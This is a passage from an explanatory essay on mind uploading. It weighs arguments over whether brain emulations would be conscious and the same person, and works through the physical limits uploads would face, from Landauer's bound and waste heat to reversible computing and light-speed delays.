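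The argument also requires that the chips match the neurons perfectly and that a computer can calculate whatever the neurons do. Chalmers grants both conditions for the sake of argument. Most of the critics below reject at least one of them or deny that software in a data centre has the same organisation as a brain full of chips.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) based his argument on the claims that brain processes cause intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, and that running a program is never enough by itself to produce it. A simulated five-alarm fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so he saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

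Searle applied this argument directly to brain emulation. According to *Objections and Responses*, a set of University of St Andrews teaching notes, he argued that a program that copies only the formal pattern of neuron firings leaves out the brain's causal properties, which are what matter. But he thought that brains were machines, and that another machine with the same causal powers could think.

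Functionalists reply that a simulation can have some of the real properties of what it simulates. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator really adds and that people can play games on a simulated Atari. Chalmers distinguishes properties that depend on material, such as wetness, from properties that depend only on organisation, such as being a computer. He puts consciousness in the second group because of the replacement argument.

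Searle's analogy can't show which group consciousness belongs to. He also never identified the causal powers that a brain has and a program lacks, so nobody can check a chip for them. But he was right that an emulation's accuracy alone doesn't prove that it is conscious. It could predict every word a person would say and still have no consciousness, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists therefore need a further argument, such as Chalmers's.

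### The wrong kind of hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a more specific objection. Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and being one definite experience among many possible ones. He concludes that a physical system can have experiences with these features only if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that the whole has causal power over itself beyond what the parts have separately. A number called Φ (phi) measures this additional causal power.

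Φ depends on the physical wiring, not the program. Larissa Albantakis and Tononi argue in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) that a present-day computer, whatever software it ran, would probably divide causally into many small pieces with little integration. Tononi and Christof Koch accept the consequence in *Consciousness* (2014) that a digital computer faithfully simulating a human brain would experience "next to nothing". Murray Shanahan, in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism.

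Yet IIT doesn't require living tissue. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain whose causal structure closely matched a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a human being. On their theory, then, a person could in principle move into a machine whose physical units were connected much as the neurons had been. But that machine would be a special-purpose device. Copying the person onto ordinary graphics processors, which the growth argument relies on, would not work.

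Functionalists can use the replacement argument here too. If a central computer took over the work of more and more neurons, Φ would collapse while the patient carried on as before, so the patient would be another Joe. The theory's defenders accept this and hold that what a system is can be completely independent of what it does.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a different problem in 2019, called the unfolding argument. For any limited stretch of time, a network with feedback loops can be unrolled into a larger network without loops that gives the same output for every input. By IIT's measure, the looped network may be conscious and the unrolled one is not. Scientists test theories of consciousness mainly by what people report, and these two networks would produce identical reports, so no such test could show that IIT was right about them. This seems a serious problem for IIT, and it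 should worry functionalists too, because a report from an emulation can't confirm their theory either.

### Brains as living things

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the fullest recent case that consciousness is a property of living things. He makes two claims that are easier to judge separately.

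One objection is that nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at impractically many points. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need something like a metabolism. Seth draws on the philosophers Rosa Cao, who describes how evolution has tied brain functions to their particular chemistry, and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that swapping living parts for silicon would inevitably change how the system behaves. If behaviour changes, Chalmers's thought experiment does not imply that experience stays the same.

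Seth also claims that life itself matters to consciousness. He thinks conscious perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what is causing its signals. Many of these guesses concern the body, whose heart rate and blood oxygen the brain must keep within safe limits. In his view, moods and emotions are perceptions of how well the brain is doing this. Each cell also works to stay alive by constantly rebuilding itself, which no computer does. In his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for this and that his is a minority view.

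He also says that anyone who expects a whole brain emulation to be conscious has already assumed computational functionalism. He thinks it is contradictory to want an extremely detailed emulation, because the need for detail suggests that something beyond computation is involved. That doesn't follow, since modellers may want every detail only because they don't yet know which details affect how neurons fire.

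The nitric oxide example also applies differently to a complete emulation than to a chip in living tissue. The emulation has no real gas to detect, so it has to calculate where the gas would have gone. That might take a great deal of computation, but it is ordinary physics. So Seth's first claim is a stronger objection to the surgeon's story than to the emulation. But that story was the reason for thinking that the emulation would be conscious, and Seth says that people learn little about this world by imagining procedures that nature probably rules out. Functionalists might answer that exact copies were never necessary, since brains lose neurons every day and nobody suspects that this ends experience. That answer covers small errors but not the replacement of the whole brain.

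On the importance of life, Johannes Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) treats biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter, and sees no fundamental conflict between biology and functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a proposal by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, partly continuous and closely tied to the system's energy supply, which a machine could in principle reproduce.

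Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections of this kind by how much they exclude. Some challenge only computational functionalism, others imply that digital consciousness is unlikely, and others that it is impossible. Their scheme also allows for the view that the mind is computation but that the computation has to be analogue. Someone who holds this view would reject uploads in today's data centres but might accept them on different hardware.

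### Mistaking the model for the thing

In *The Cyborg Myth*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2026) puts the chance that uploading will ever happen and make people immortal at "basically zero". He says the idea rests on an elementary error, mistaking the map for the territory. In his view, computationalists take an abstract pattern that scientists have extracted from a living brain and treat it as if it were the mind.

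Jaeger compares the replacement argument with the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. A plank has a fixed shape and job, so a new one can do exactly what the old one did. But a neuron grows, responds to hormones and to neighbouring cells of other kinds, and behaves differently depending on its history. Researchers choose which of its activities to call its function, and he thinks they can never complete the list. A ship can also be taken out of use for repairs, whereas neurons would have to be replaced while the patient is alive, so nobody can assume that function continues unbroken through each swap.

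Jaeger wrongly says that Chalmers's argument assumes neurons communicate only by electrical impulses. Chalmers's chips also take in and release chemicals, and he says that if glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, play a real role, the surgeon must replace those too. Chalmers also doesn't rely on the ship of Theseus, and he doubts how well that puzzle applies to people.

Jaeger argues more persuasively that no engineer could certify a replacement as complete. That is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't justify a probability near zero, because an incomplete replacement may still be good enough. He challenges his opponents to prove him wrong by carrying out the swaps. The experiment would be less decisive than he suggests. A change in the patient would show that the replacements had failed, but if she seemed unchanged, critics could still say that she had become Joe.

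Researchers who work on the brain are divided too. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from MIT's McGovern Institute, collects the views of six people there. Ila Fiete, who studies neural circuits, thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist in her group, accepts that a detailed simulation might be conscious but says no theory of consciousness is good enough for us to trust a measurement of it.

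Chalmers's argument makes it likely that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain, built from brain-like parts, would be conscious. A real upload would instead be an approximation, with errors of the kinds described in the last section, running as software on chips that each simulate many neurons in turn. Each of these differences should lower our confidence that the upload would be conscious, though nobody knows by how much.

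### One scan, two copies

Suppose functionalists are right and emulations are conscious. Anna agrees to a scan that destroys her brain, and engineers start the resulting file on two computers at the same moment. Each emulation remembers lying down for the procedure and believes that she is Anna. By lunchtime they have had different conversations. Has Anna survived, and if so, as which of them?

Showing that the software would be a person wouldn't show that it was the same person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So even if the right organisation is enough to make something conscious, it isn't enough to make it a particular person.

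On the biological view of identity, a person lasts as long as their living brain or body does. Anna therefore died during the scan, and A and B are two new people who remember her life. The number of copies makes no difference. This view is clear and consistent, but hard to reconcile with gradual replacement. If a surgeon replaced 1 percent of Anna's brain each month for a hundred months, and she went on working and seeing her friends, few people would name a month when she died. Defenders can make the odd but not absurd claim that she died gradually.

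On the psychological view, a person continues through memories, character and the right causal links between earlier and later states of mind. On this view, Anna would have survived if engineers had started only A. But B is related to Anna in exactly the same way, so if Anna is A, she is also B. That would make A and B one person, and they plainly aren't, since someone could delete B while A kept running.

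One repair is to say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with her, provided there is a single best candidate. Anna would then survive if one copy were made, but not if two equal copies were. Her survival would depend on whether a technician in another building started a second computer, even though this would change nothing about A. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable.

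The British philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the assumption that identity is what matters in survival. He discussed cases in which a person's two brain hemispheres go into different bodies and both function. He held that the original person is not identical to either successor but has with each the relation that makes ordinary survival worth having, which is mainly psychological continuity. On this view, Anna loses nothing important when the second computer starts. There would still be a practical problem, because A and B would both expect to be married to her husband.

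A stronger view holds that a person is a pattern in the way a novel is a text. A and B would both be Anna, just as two printed copies are both *Middlemarch*. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who promotes brain preservation, comes close to this view in *Killed by bad philosophy*. He calls the unique patterning of a brain's circuits the seat of the self and predicts that later generations will think people who refused uploading died of superstition. If the view is right, a backup would fully preserve the person. But the view also implies that one person can be in two places holding opposite opinions, and that deleting B against her pleas would kill nobody.

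Parfit's answer deals with Anna's case best because it gives the same verdict on A whether or not B exists, but it may not be final. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) compares identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a thoughtful person could have said that a child's father was whoever filled the role, and that there was no further fact about it. After scientists discovered DNA, many people considered genetic parentage relevant. Kent thinks that a future science of consciousness might reveal a similar fact about identity, and might show that a person can have only one true successor.

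### Kurzweil on his own copy

Kurzweil is less sure that the software would be a person, and the same person, than his predictions suggest. His essay "Who am I – What am I" appears in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a web collection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*. In it he reasons that the molecules in his body change within weeks and only their arrangement lasts. He overstates this, since a neuron keeps its DNA for life. From this turnover he concludes that he must be a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks.

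Kurzweil then imagines a perfect copy of himself, Ray 2, made while he sleeps. Ray 2 has his pattern and his memories, but Kurzweil would still be there in the morning, and would object if someone told him that his old body was no longer needed. He concludes that the copy is not him, and that copying him and then destroying the original would end him. He argues that gradual replacement has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so it must end him too. But he notes that nature is gradually replacing him all the time, and he does not resolve the puzzle.

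The weak step is his claim that gradual replacement is "entirely equivalent" to copying and destroying. Both processes end in the same state, but only gradual replacement keeps the brain working and the stream of consciousness unbroken throughout. Chalmers thinks this difference may matter. He considers gradual uploading the safest kind and is reasonably confident that a person would survive it. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate.

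He has reason to, because he has two arguments with opposite conclusions. If Anna's original brain had survived the scan, nearly everyone would say that she was the woman in the chair and the emulation was a copy, and it is hard to see how killing her would turn the copy into her. But if she survives replacement over a hundred months, she should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and so should survive a destructive scan, which is the limit of that series.

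A 2009 survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. Among those who held the psychological view of identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who held the biological view.

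Kurzweil predicts that people will have backups, but by the reasoning in his own essay, a backup restored after an accident would be Ray 2.

The Chinese philosopher Wang Huaping, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, combines the two questions in a dilemma. If the upload is not conscious, its continued existence is meaningless, and if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". He argues for the second half on the grounds that consciousness depends on one particular physical system and can't move to another. That will not trouble anyone who accepts Parfit's view, which doesn't require a transfer.

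### What the answers mean for the singularity claim

The growth argument requires only that emulations can do useful work. An emulation that designs better chips adds to output whether or not it feels anything, and a company that runs thousands of copies of one engineer doesn't need to know which of them is the original. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system does, from consciousness, and allows that a good enough simulation might be intelligent without being conscious. He also suggests that some biological forms of intelligence may be impossible to simulate. In that case, emulations would fall short in their work as well as in their experience, and growth would suffer.

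If emulations work but feel nothing, the claim that humanity passes through the singularity and flourishes is false, however large the resulting civilisation becomes. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them as a Disneyland without children. Kent remarks that unconscious emulations would presumably have no ethical weight. A society of them could still cover the solar system in machinery and meet Kurzweil's test of being human, because its minds would descend from human designs.

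People who upload might never find out whether the emulations are conscious. The emulations would insist that they were. Kurzweil predicts that humans will come to believe them, and calls this a political and psychological forecast that science can't verify. Chalmers expects that once people have friends with partly silicon brains, doubting that those friends are conscious will seem like doubting that people of another ethnicity are. Neither prediction is evidence that the emulations would be conscious. Seth compares the impression that a machine is conscious to a visual illusion, which persists even in people who know it is an illusion.

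If emulations are conscious but are new people, much less goes wrong. Humanity already survives through children, who are different people from their parents, and it could survive through uploads in the same way. But the promise to individuals would fail, because Anna would have died in the scanner and only her successors would escape ageing. Fewer people would volunteer, though growth would need very few volunteers if copying were cheap. Schons expects the first emulation to be a generic one built from many people's scans. It would raise no question of survival, since it wouldn't be a copy of any particular person, but it could still be conscious.

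A population copied from a few scans would also be an odd kind of human survival. Kent asks whether running exactly the same life a thousand times is worth a thousand lives or only one, and finds the answer unclear. Uploads with different jobs would soon diverge, so his question would not apply to them exactly, but a trillion people copied from twelve volunteers would preserve much less of humanity than a population of that size normally would.

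The uploads' hardware could matter more than their number. If Tononi is right, an upload on ordinary processors would feel almost nothing, while one on a machine wired like a brain might feel as much as the person it was copied from. Both would do the same work, so an employer would have no commercial reason to pay extra for the conscious one.

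## Which limits fall for software people and which remain

If emulations work and are people, uploading would remove some biological limits and turn others into engineering problems. It would not change the limits set by physics, which apply to any mind.

### Ageing, accidents and theft

In his 2005 chapter in The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil promises that people will be able to live "as long as we want" and adds that this is subtly different from living forever. Backups would make that possible. Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploads, estimates that uploads could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. If an emulation takes up 1 to 3 petabytes across 20,000 chips, each chip would have to write 170 to 500 megabytes a second, which ordinary solid-state drives can manage. An accident would then erase a few minutes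 of memory, at least for anyone who accepts that a restored backup is the same person.

An upload's mind might still age even though it has no ageing body. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems, grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. After a few centuries of subjective time, an upload could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. This is untested, since nobody has lived that long. If he is right, faster uploads would retire sooner in calendar time, because an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three centuries in about 110 days.

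Uploads would also face new dangers. In Hanson's scenario, most uploads are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. He expects them to see deletion as forgetting part of their lives, but anyone who thinks each copy is a person would see it as death. He worries more about theft. A thief with a stolen backup could secretly run many copies of it, torture them for information or put them to work, and the victim might never know.

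A million copies of one engineer would share the same blind spots, and a malicious program that worked on one would probably work on all of them. Backups protect against accidents only if people store them far apart, and while every copy is on Earth, a large enough disaster could still destroy them all.

### Copying, speed and the design of the mind

A copy of an upload has all the original's skills, so it needs no upbringing. Sending its 1 to 3 petabytes over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes two to seven hours. But each copy also needs hardware to run on. At 20,000 chips each, a million uploads would need 20 billion high-end chips, far more than anyone makes. Chip production therefore replaces childhood as the limit on reproduction, and the economic effects depend on how quickly the number of chip factories can grow.

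Uploads may not think as much faster than humans as the speed of their hardware suggests. Kurzweil points out that the basic operations of neurons are several million times slower than electronic circuits. But a computer performs a great many operations to reproduce what one neuron does, and the Fudan University simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so one upload running at 1,000 times human speed would cost about as much as 1,000 uploads running at human speed.

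Adding chips speeds up a mind only if they can exchange signals quickly enough. Neighbouring parts of a brain influence each other within about a millisecond, so the chips that model them have that long to exchange signals at normal speed. At 1,000 times normal speed they have a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. At a million times, they have a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. Chips modelling distant brain regions could be further apart, since signals between those regions take longer in a biological brain too, but a fast mind would still need a compact machine. On today's chips, a mind running at 1,000 times normal speed would need 14 gigawatts, the output of about fourteen large nuclear reactors, within a few hundred metres.

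Speeding up a mind would not speed up the physical world. To a mind running 1,000 times faster, a hand that takes half a second to reach a cup would seem to take more than eight minutes. Hanson therefore expects fast uploads to use smaller bodies, which move more quickly, with one about a millimetre tall for a mind at that speed-up. Chemical reactions, experiments and building work would all seem very slow.

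The skull would no longer limit the size of an uploaded mind, and engineers could in principle add neurons or alter existing ones. Hanson doubts that they would get far at first. He assumes that people will learn to copy brains before they understand them, so engineers would find a limited set of useful tweaks and no way to reorganise a mind. Even a small tweak could do harm that appears only later, for example by introducing an error in a learning rule.

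Copying makes such changes easier to test. Engineers could alter a copy, run it at 1,000 times normal speed and watch ten years of its life in under four days. But if uploads are conscious, each failed test leaves a damaged person whom someone has to look after or delete. Successful edits are risky too, because an employer who found a change that made workers more diligent and less likely to refuse orders would have a strong reason to use it, and could apply it to every copy overnight.

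### Life without air

An upload needs no air, food, water or gravity, which is Moravec's main reason for thinking machines are better suited to space than people. It still needs electricity, spare parts, a steady temperature and a way to get rid of heat. An adult body gets about 100 watts from food. Schons's estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, at 700 watts a chip, comes to 14 megawatts, about as much power as 140,000 human bodies use.

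Vacuum makes cooling harder. On Earth, air and water carry heat away, but a machine in space can only radiate it. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a 14-megawatt upload would need roughly 30,000 square metres of radiating surface, about four football pitches. Cosmic rays also flip bits in computer memory, so the machine would need shielding or constant error correction. With today's hardware, an upload would be much harder to sustain in space than an astronaut, although its power use could fall greatly, unlike the astronaut's needs.

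### The price of erasing a bit

How far the energy needed for computing could fall depends partly on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer found. Von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recounts that Landauer showed this is true only of operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three possible inputs.

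At the level of individual particles, physics never merges two different states into one, so information that disappears from the chip has to go somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

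According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing low-energy circuits, each switching event in today's ordinary chips uses about a million times as much energy as Landauer's bound. These chips represent a bit as electric charge and discard the whole charge when the bit changes.

If an emulation performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, which lies between the estimates discussed earlier, and erases 100 bits in each, it would use about 0.3 watts at Landauer's bound. The same emulation on 20,000 of today's chips uses 14 megawatts, about 50 million times as much. Switching energy accounts for a factor of a million. The remaining factor of 50 arises largely because the number of chips was chosen to hold the model in memory, and because chips use power to move data.

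### A billion uploads on Earth

A billion uploads on today's hardware would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 700 times as much energy as humanity uses now and about 8 percent of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Better hardware changes this completely:

| Hardware | Power per upload | Power for a billion | Uploads that present human energy use could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 14 megawatts | 14,000 terawatts | 1.5 million |
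| Ordinary transistors at their floor | 1 kilowatt | 1 terawatt | 20 billion |
| As efficient as a human brain | 20 watts | 20 gigawatts | 1 trillion |
| Landauer's bound | 0.3 watts | 0.3 gigawatts | 70 trillion |

*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) puts the floor for ordinary transistors at about 10 attojoules (10⁻¹⁷ joules) per switch. Lowering the voltage much further makes transistors unreliable. The table assumes one switch per erased bit, but a single logic gate uses several, so an upload would probably need several kilowatts, plus the energy needed to move data.

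Even so, the table shows that a large population of uploads would need hardware several thousand times more efficient than today's, not hardware near Landauer's bound. For more than six decades the number of computations per unit of energy doubled about every year and a half, and at that pace a 14,000-fold gain would take about 21 years. It would take much longer if progress slowed as transistors neared their floor.

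All this depends on how much computing an emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 study that estimates a human brain would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. At the top of that range, an upload that erased 100 bits per operation would use about 290 gigawatts even at Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. One upload would then use more than 1 percent as much energy as all of humanity uses now, and no improvement in ordinary hardware could reduce that.

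The waste heat has consequences of its own. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much a planet warms when its inhabitants release heat at its surface:

warming = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the planet's present temperature, 288 kelvin for Earth. Q is the waste heat per square metre of surface, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. A billion uploads on today's chips would give a Q of about 27 watts per square metre, compared with 0.04 from all human activity now. The formula then gives about 8°C of warming, on top of any from greenhouse gases.

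Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C could be enough to collapse global biodiversity, and that 12°C would make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Solar power would do less damage, because Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that panels would collect. Ideal panels would cause about 2.5°C of warming, and real ones would cause more because they are darker than the ground they cover and much less efficient.

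They also conclude more broadly that if energy use grows by 1 percent a year, waste heat makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. They describe three possible outcomes: the species dies out, it stops increasing its energy use, or it moves energy production and heavy industry into space. The calculation is deliberately simple, with one average temperature for the whole planet and constant growth for centuries, but exponential growth makes the result hard to avoid. Cutting waste heat by 90 percent would delay it by only about 230 years at 1 percent growth.

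An upload economy could reach the limit much sooner. At 1 percent growth a year, energy use would take about 650 years to reach 700 times its present level. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks an economy of uploads might, and energy use kept pace, it would take less than ten months. Making hardware 14,000 times more efficient would delay this by only about fourteen doublings, or fourteen months.

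Heat is a better reason to expect early expansion into space than Kurzweil's argument about running out of matter, because heat becomes a problem long before matter does. But heat threatens biological life much more than uploads. Hanson describes dense cities of uploads where about half the volume is pipes that bring in ice slurry and carry away water close to boiling. Machines like these could keep running in a climate that killed everyone outside. Whether heat made industry leave the planet would then depend on whether biological humans still had the power to insist on it.

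### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. The Toffoli gate, for example, computes without erasing. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The first two bits don't change, so applying the gate again restores the original state. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run on gates of this kind. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backwards to return its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything.

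Running backwards takes time and memory. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, treat a computation as a chain of states, of which the computer can save only a limited number. If it erases nothing, each additional saved state doubles the length of chain it can handle but nearly triples the number of moves it makes. With eleven saved states, it can handle a chain of 1,024 steps, which takes about 59,000 moves by Bennett's method.

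Reversible steps also use energy in practice, because moving charge quickly through a circuit generates heat. The slower the step, the less energy it wastes. If the computer runs fast enough, a reversible step uses more energy than an erasure, and erasing after every step uses the least energy overall. Even when an erasure uses five times as much energy as a reversible step, Thumann and Soloveichik find that minimizing erasures can take more energy than erasing after every step. At low speeds reversible computing uses much less energy, but a computer with limited memory must still erase something now and then.

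This is awkward for uploads because, in the simplest version of the scheme, each saved state would be a copy of the entire emulation, and memory is already the main constraint on running even one. The model leaves room for improvement because it treats the state as a single block, whereas parts of a brain might advance and reverse separately.

Reversible computing also saves less energy at higher speeds. Hanson explains on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a reversible gate running at half speed erases half as many bits per operation. Engineers can use this to save energy by running more chips more slowly, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Two chips at half speed do the work of one and together use half the power. This suits brains, whose billions of neurons work in parallel. But it needs more hardware spread over a larger space, whereas a fast upload needs a compact machine with quick gates.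 Reversible computing would therefore favour many slow uploads over a few fast ones. At the speed with the lowest total cost, Hanson expects half the budget to go on hardware and half on energy and cooling, so uploads would still have large energy bills.

Engineers have built only small reversible chips. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a London company, tested a chip that used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional one doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. It was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply. A 30 percent saving is a useful proof of concept, but it would only reduce 14 megawatts to just under 10.

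Earlier attempts at reversible logic give reason for caution. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that made test chips, many of which worked, but none led to a commercial product. He blames the inductors, which store energy between steps, because conventional ones lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors might solve the problem for small chips that control quantum computers, but converting a top AI chip, which is much more like the hardware uploads would run on, would take hundreds of layers of them.

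Loss proposes a more radical design in which the spin of a single particle carries each bit. Nobody has built the gate, but in his simulations a version made from existing components and run at 4 kelvin uses about 125 times the energy of Landauer's bound at that temperature, and a better design could go below the bound. He estimates an energy advantage of 100 to 30,000 times over ordinary transistors, including refrigeration but not the control electronics.

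Cold surroundings would help all of these designs, because Landauer's bound falls with temperature. Refrigeration on Earth doesn't avoid the limit, because the refrigerator has to push the heat out into a warm environment. A machine in deep space could radiate its heat to a sky at 2.7 kelvin, but cold surfaces radiate very little. Cooling the machine from 300 to 30 kelvin would lower the bound by a factor of 10 and the heat each square metre can radiate by a factor of 10,000, so it would need 1,000 times as much radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

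### Distance for fast minds

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a felt second lasts a thousandth of a real one, and light crosses only 300 kilometres in that time. A reply to a question sent from London to New York would take at least about 37 felt seconds to arrive. A message would take 21 felt minutes to reach the Moon and between two and fifteen felt days to reach Mars. Hanson calculates that uploads running at this speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because at greater distances the delay would exceed normal human reaction times.

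In *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to a writer named Henson, who doubted that a widely scattered set of computers could form a single mind. Hanson answers that communication delay has not stopped societies from forming. People shared cultures when messages took weeks, and many cultures survive today although everyone can talk almost instantly. That seems right about cultures, but it doesn't answer Henson's doubt about a single mind.

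Sandberg, who has studied hypothetical planet-sized computers, points out that the faster the parts of a system work, the longer the delays between them seem from inside. A fast mind therefore has to be small or do without long-range communication. A mind spread around the Earth would need about 67 milliseconds to send a signal to its far side, so it could perhaps think at something like human speed, but not 1,000 times faster.

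Delay also makes leaving Earth less attractive to fast minds, even though uploads could survive in space more easily than humans. A six-month flight to Mars would feel like 500 years to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human. The traveller could be switched off for the journey, but everyone at home would still live through those five centuries. Moravec's laser messages would cut the trip to days or weeks of felt time, if somebody had already built a computer at the other end. Hanson concludes that slow transport would discourage space travel enormously.

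### Can intelligence overrule nature?

Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by the website Edge, argued that intelligence will shape the cosmos more than gravity or any other natural force. He said it would overrule those forces by manipulating the natural laws with great subtlety, "not by literally repealing" them. In his example, people would see an asteroid heading for Earth and destroy it with a probe. In 2022 NASA did something similar on a small scale by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid and changing its orbit.

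Intelligent beings can change an asteroid's path by pushing it. But the speed of light and Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, limit what anyone can do, however intelligent. Intelligence can work around such limits only where they don't strictly apply, as reversible computing does by avoiding erasure.

Lloyd calculated how fast the laws of physics allow a computer to run. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinct state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into energy could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It would be a billion-degree plasma resembling a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd doesn't suggest that anyone could build it. For ordinary matter, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram,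 enough to run 10²² of the uploads in the energy example.

Heat would stop such a machine long before it reached its speed limit. If a kilogram of ordinary matter performed 10⁴⁰ operations a second and erased just one bit in each, it would give off about 170 times as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. Reversible computing could not remove all the heat, because correcting errors requires erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that his plasma computer would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, to correct even one error in every ten billion operations.

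Kurzweil predicted that intelligence would saturate the solar system in the 22nd century, and assumed that computing capacity would grow at least a thousandfold per decade. Starting from his estimate of 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains, growth at that rate would take about 140 years to reach Lloyd's limit for all the matter in the planets, which agrees with his date. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the Sun's entire output could support only about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, and computing would need all of it within about 70 years. To reach his figure, civilisation would have to erase fewer than one bit in every 10²⁰ operations. No physical law forbids this, but the best reversible chip so far saves 30 percent of the energy.

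His hopes of getting round the speed of light are weaker, as he partly admits. He mentions experiments in which measuring one particle seems to affect a distant one instantly, but accepts that this transmits only randomness, not information. He then suggests that wormholes, hypothetical short cuts through space, may exist, and that sufficiently intelligent beings would find and use them. He calls this a conjecture, and intelligence can find a short cut only if one exists.

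If there is one, he says, intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years. He calculates that thousandfold growth per decade for thirty decades gives a factor of 10⁹⁰, and compares this with an estimate, credited to Lloyd, that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* presents its figures as upper bounds on what all matter could have computed since the universe began, so they are not evidence that anyone could reach that matter.

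Without short cuts, growth in computing capacity has to slow down. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. Once its matter is computing as efficiently as it can, its capacity grows no faster than that volume. After 300 years of expansion, the next doubling would take 78 years, whereas Kurzweil's extrapolation requires one every year.

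## How copying people could speed up growth

The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make hardware to run them. In a standard economic model, this would greatly speed up growth even if uploads were no cleverer than the people they were copied from.

### Workers that money can buy

Economists often write a country's yearly output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is the number of workers. A is productivity, which rises when people find better ways of using the same workers and machines. The exponent α measures how much capital matters compared with labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set it at 0.3 in *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

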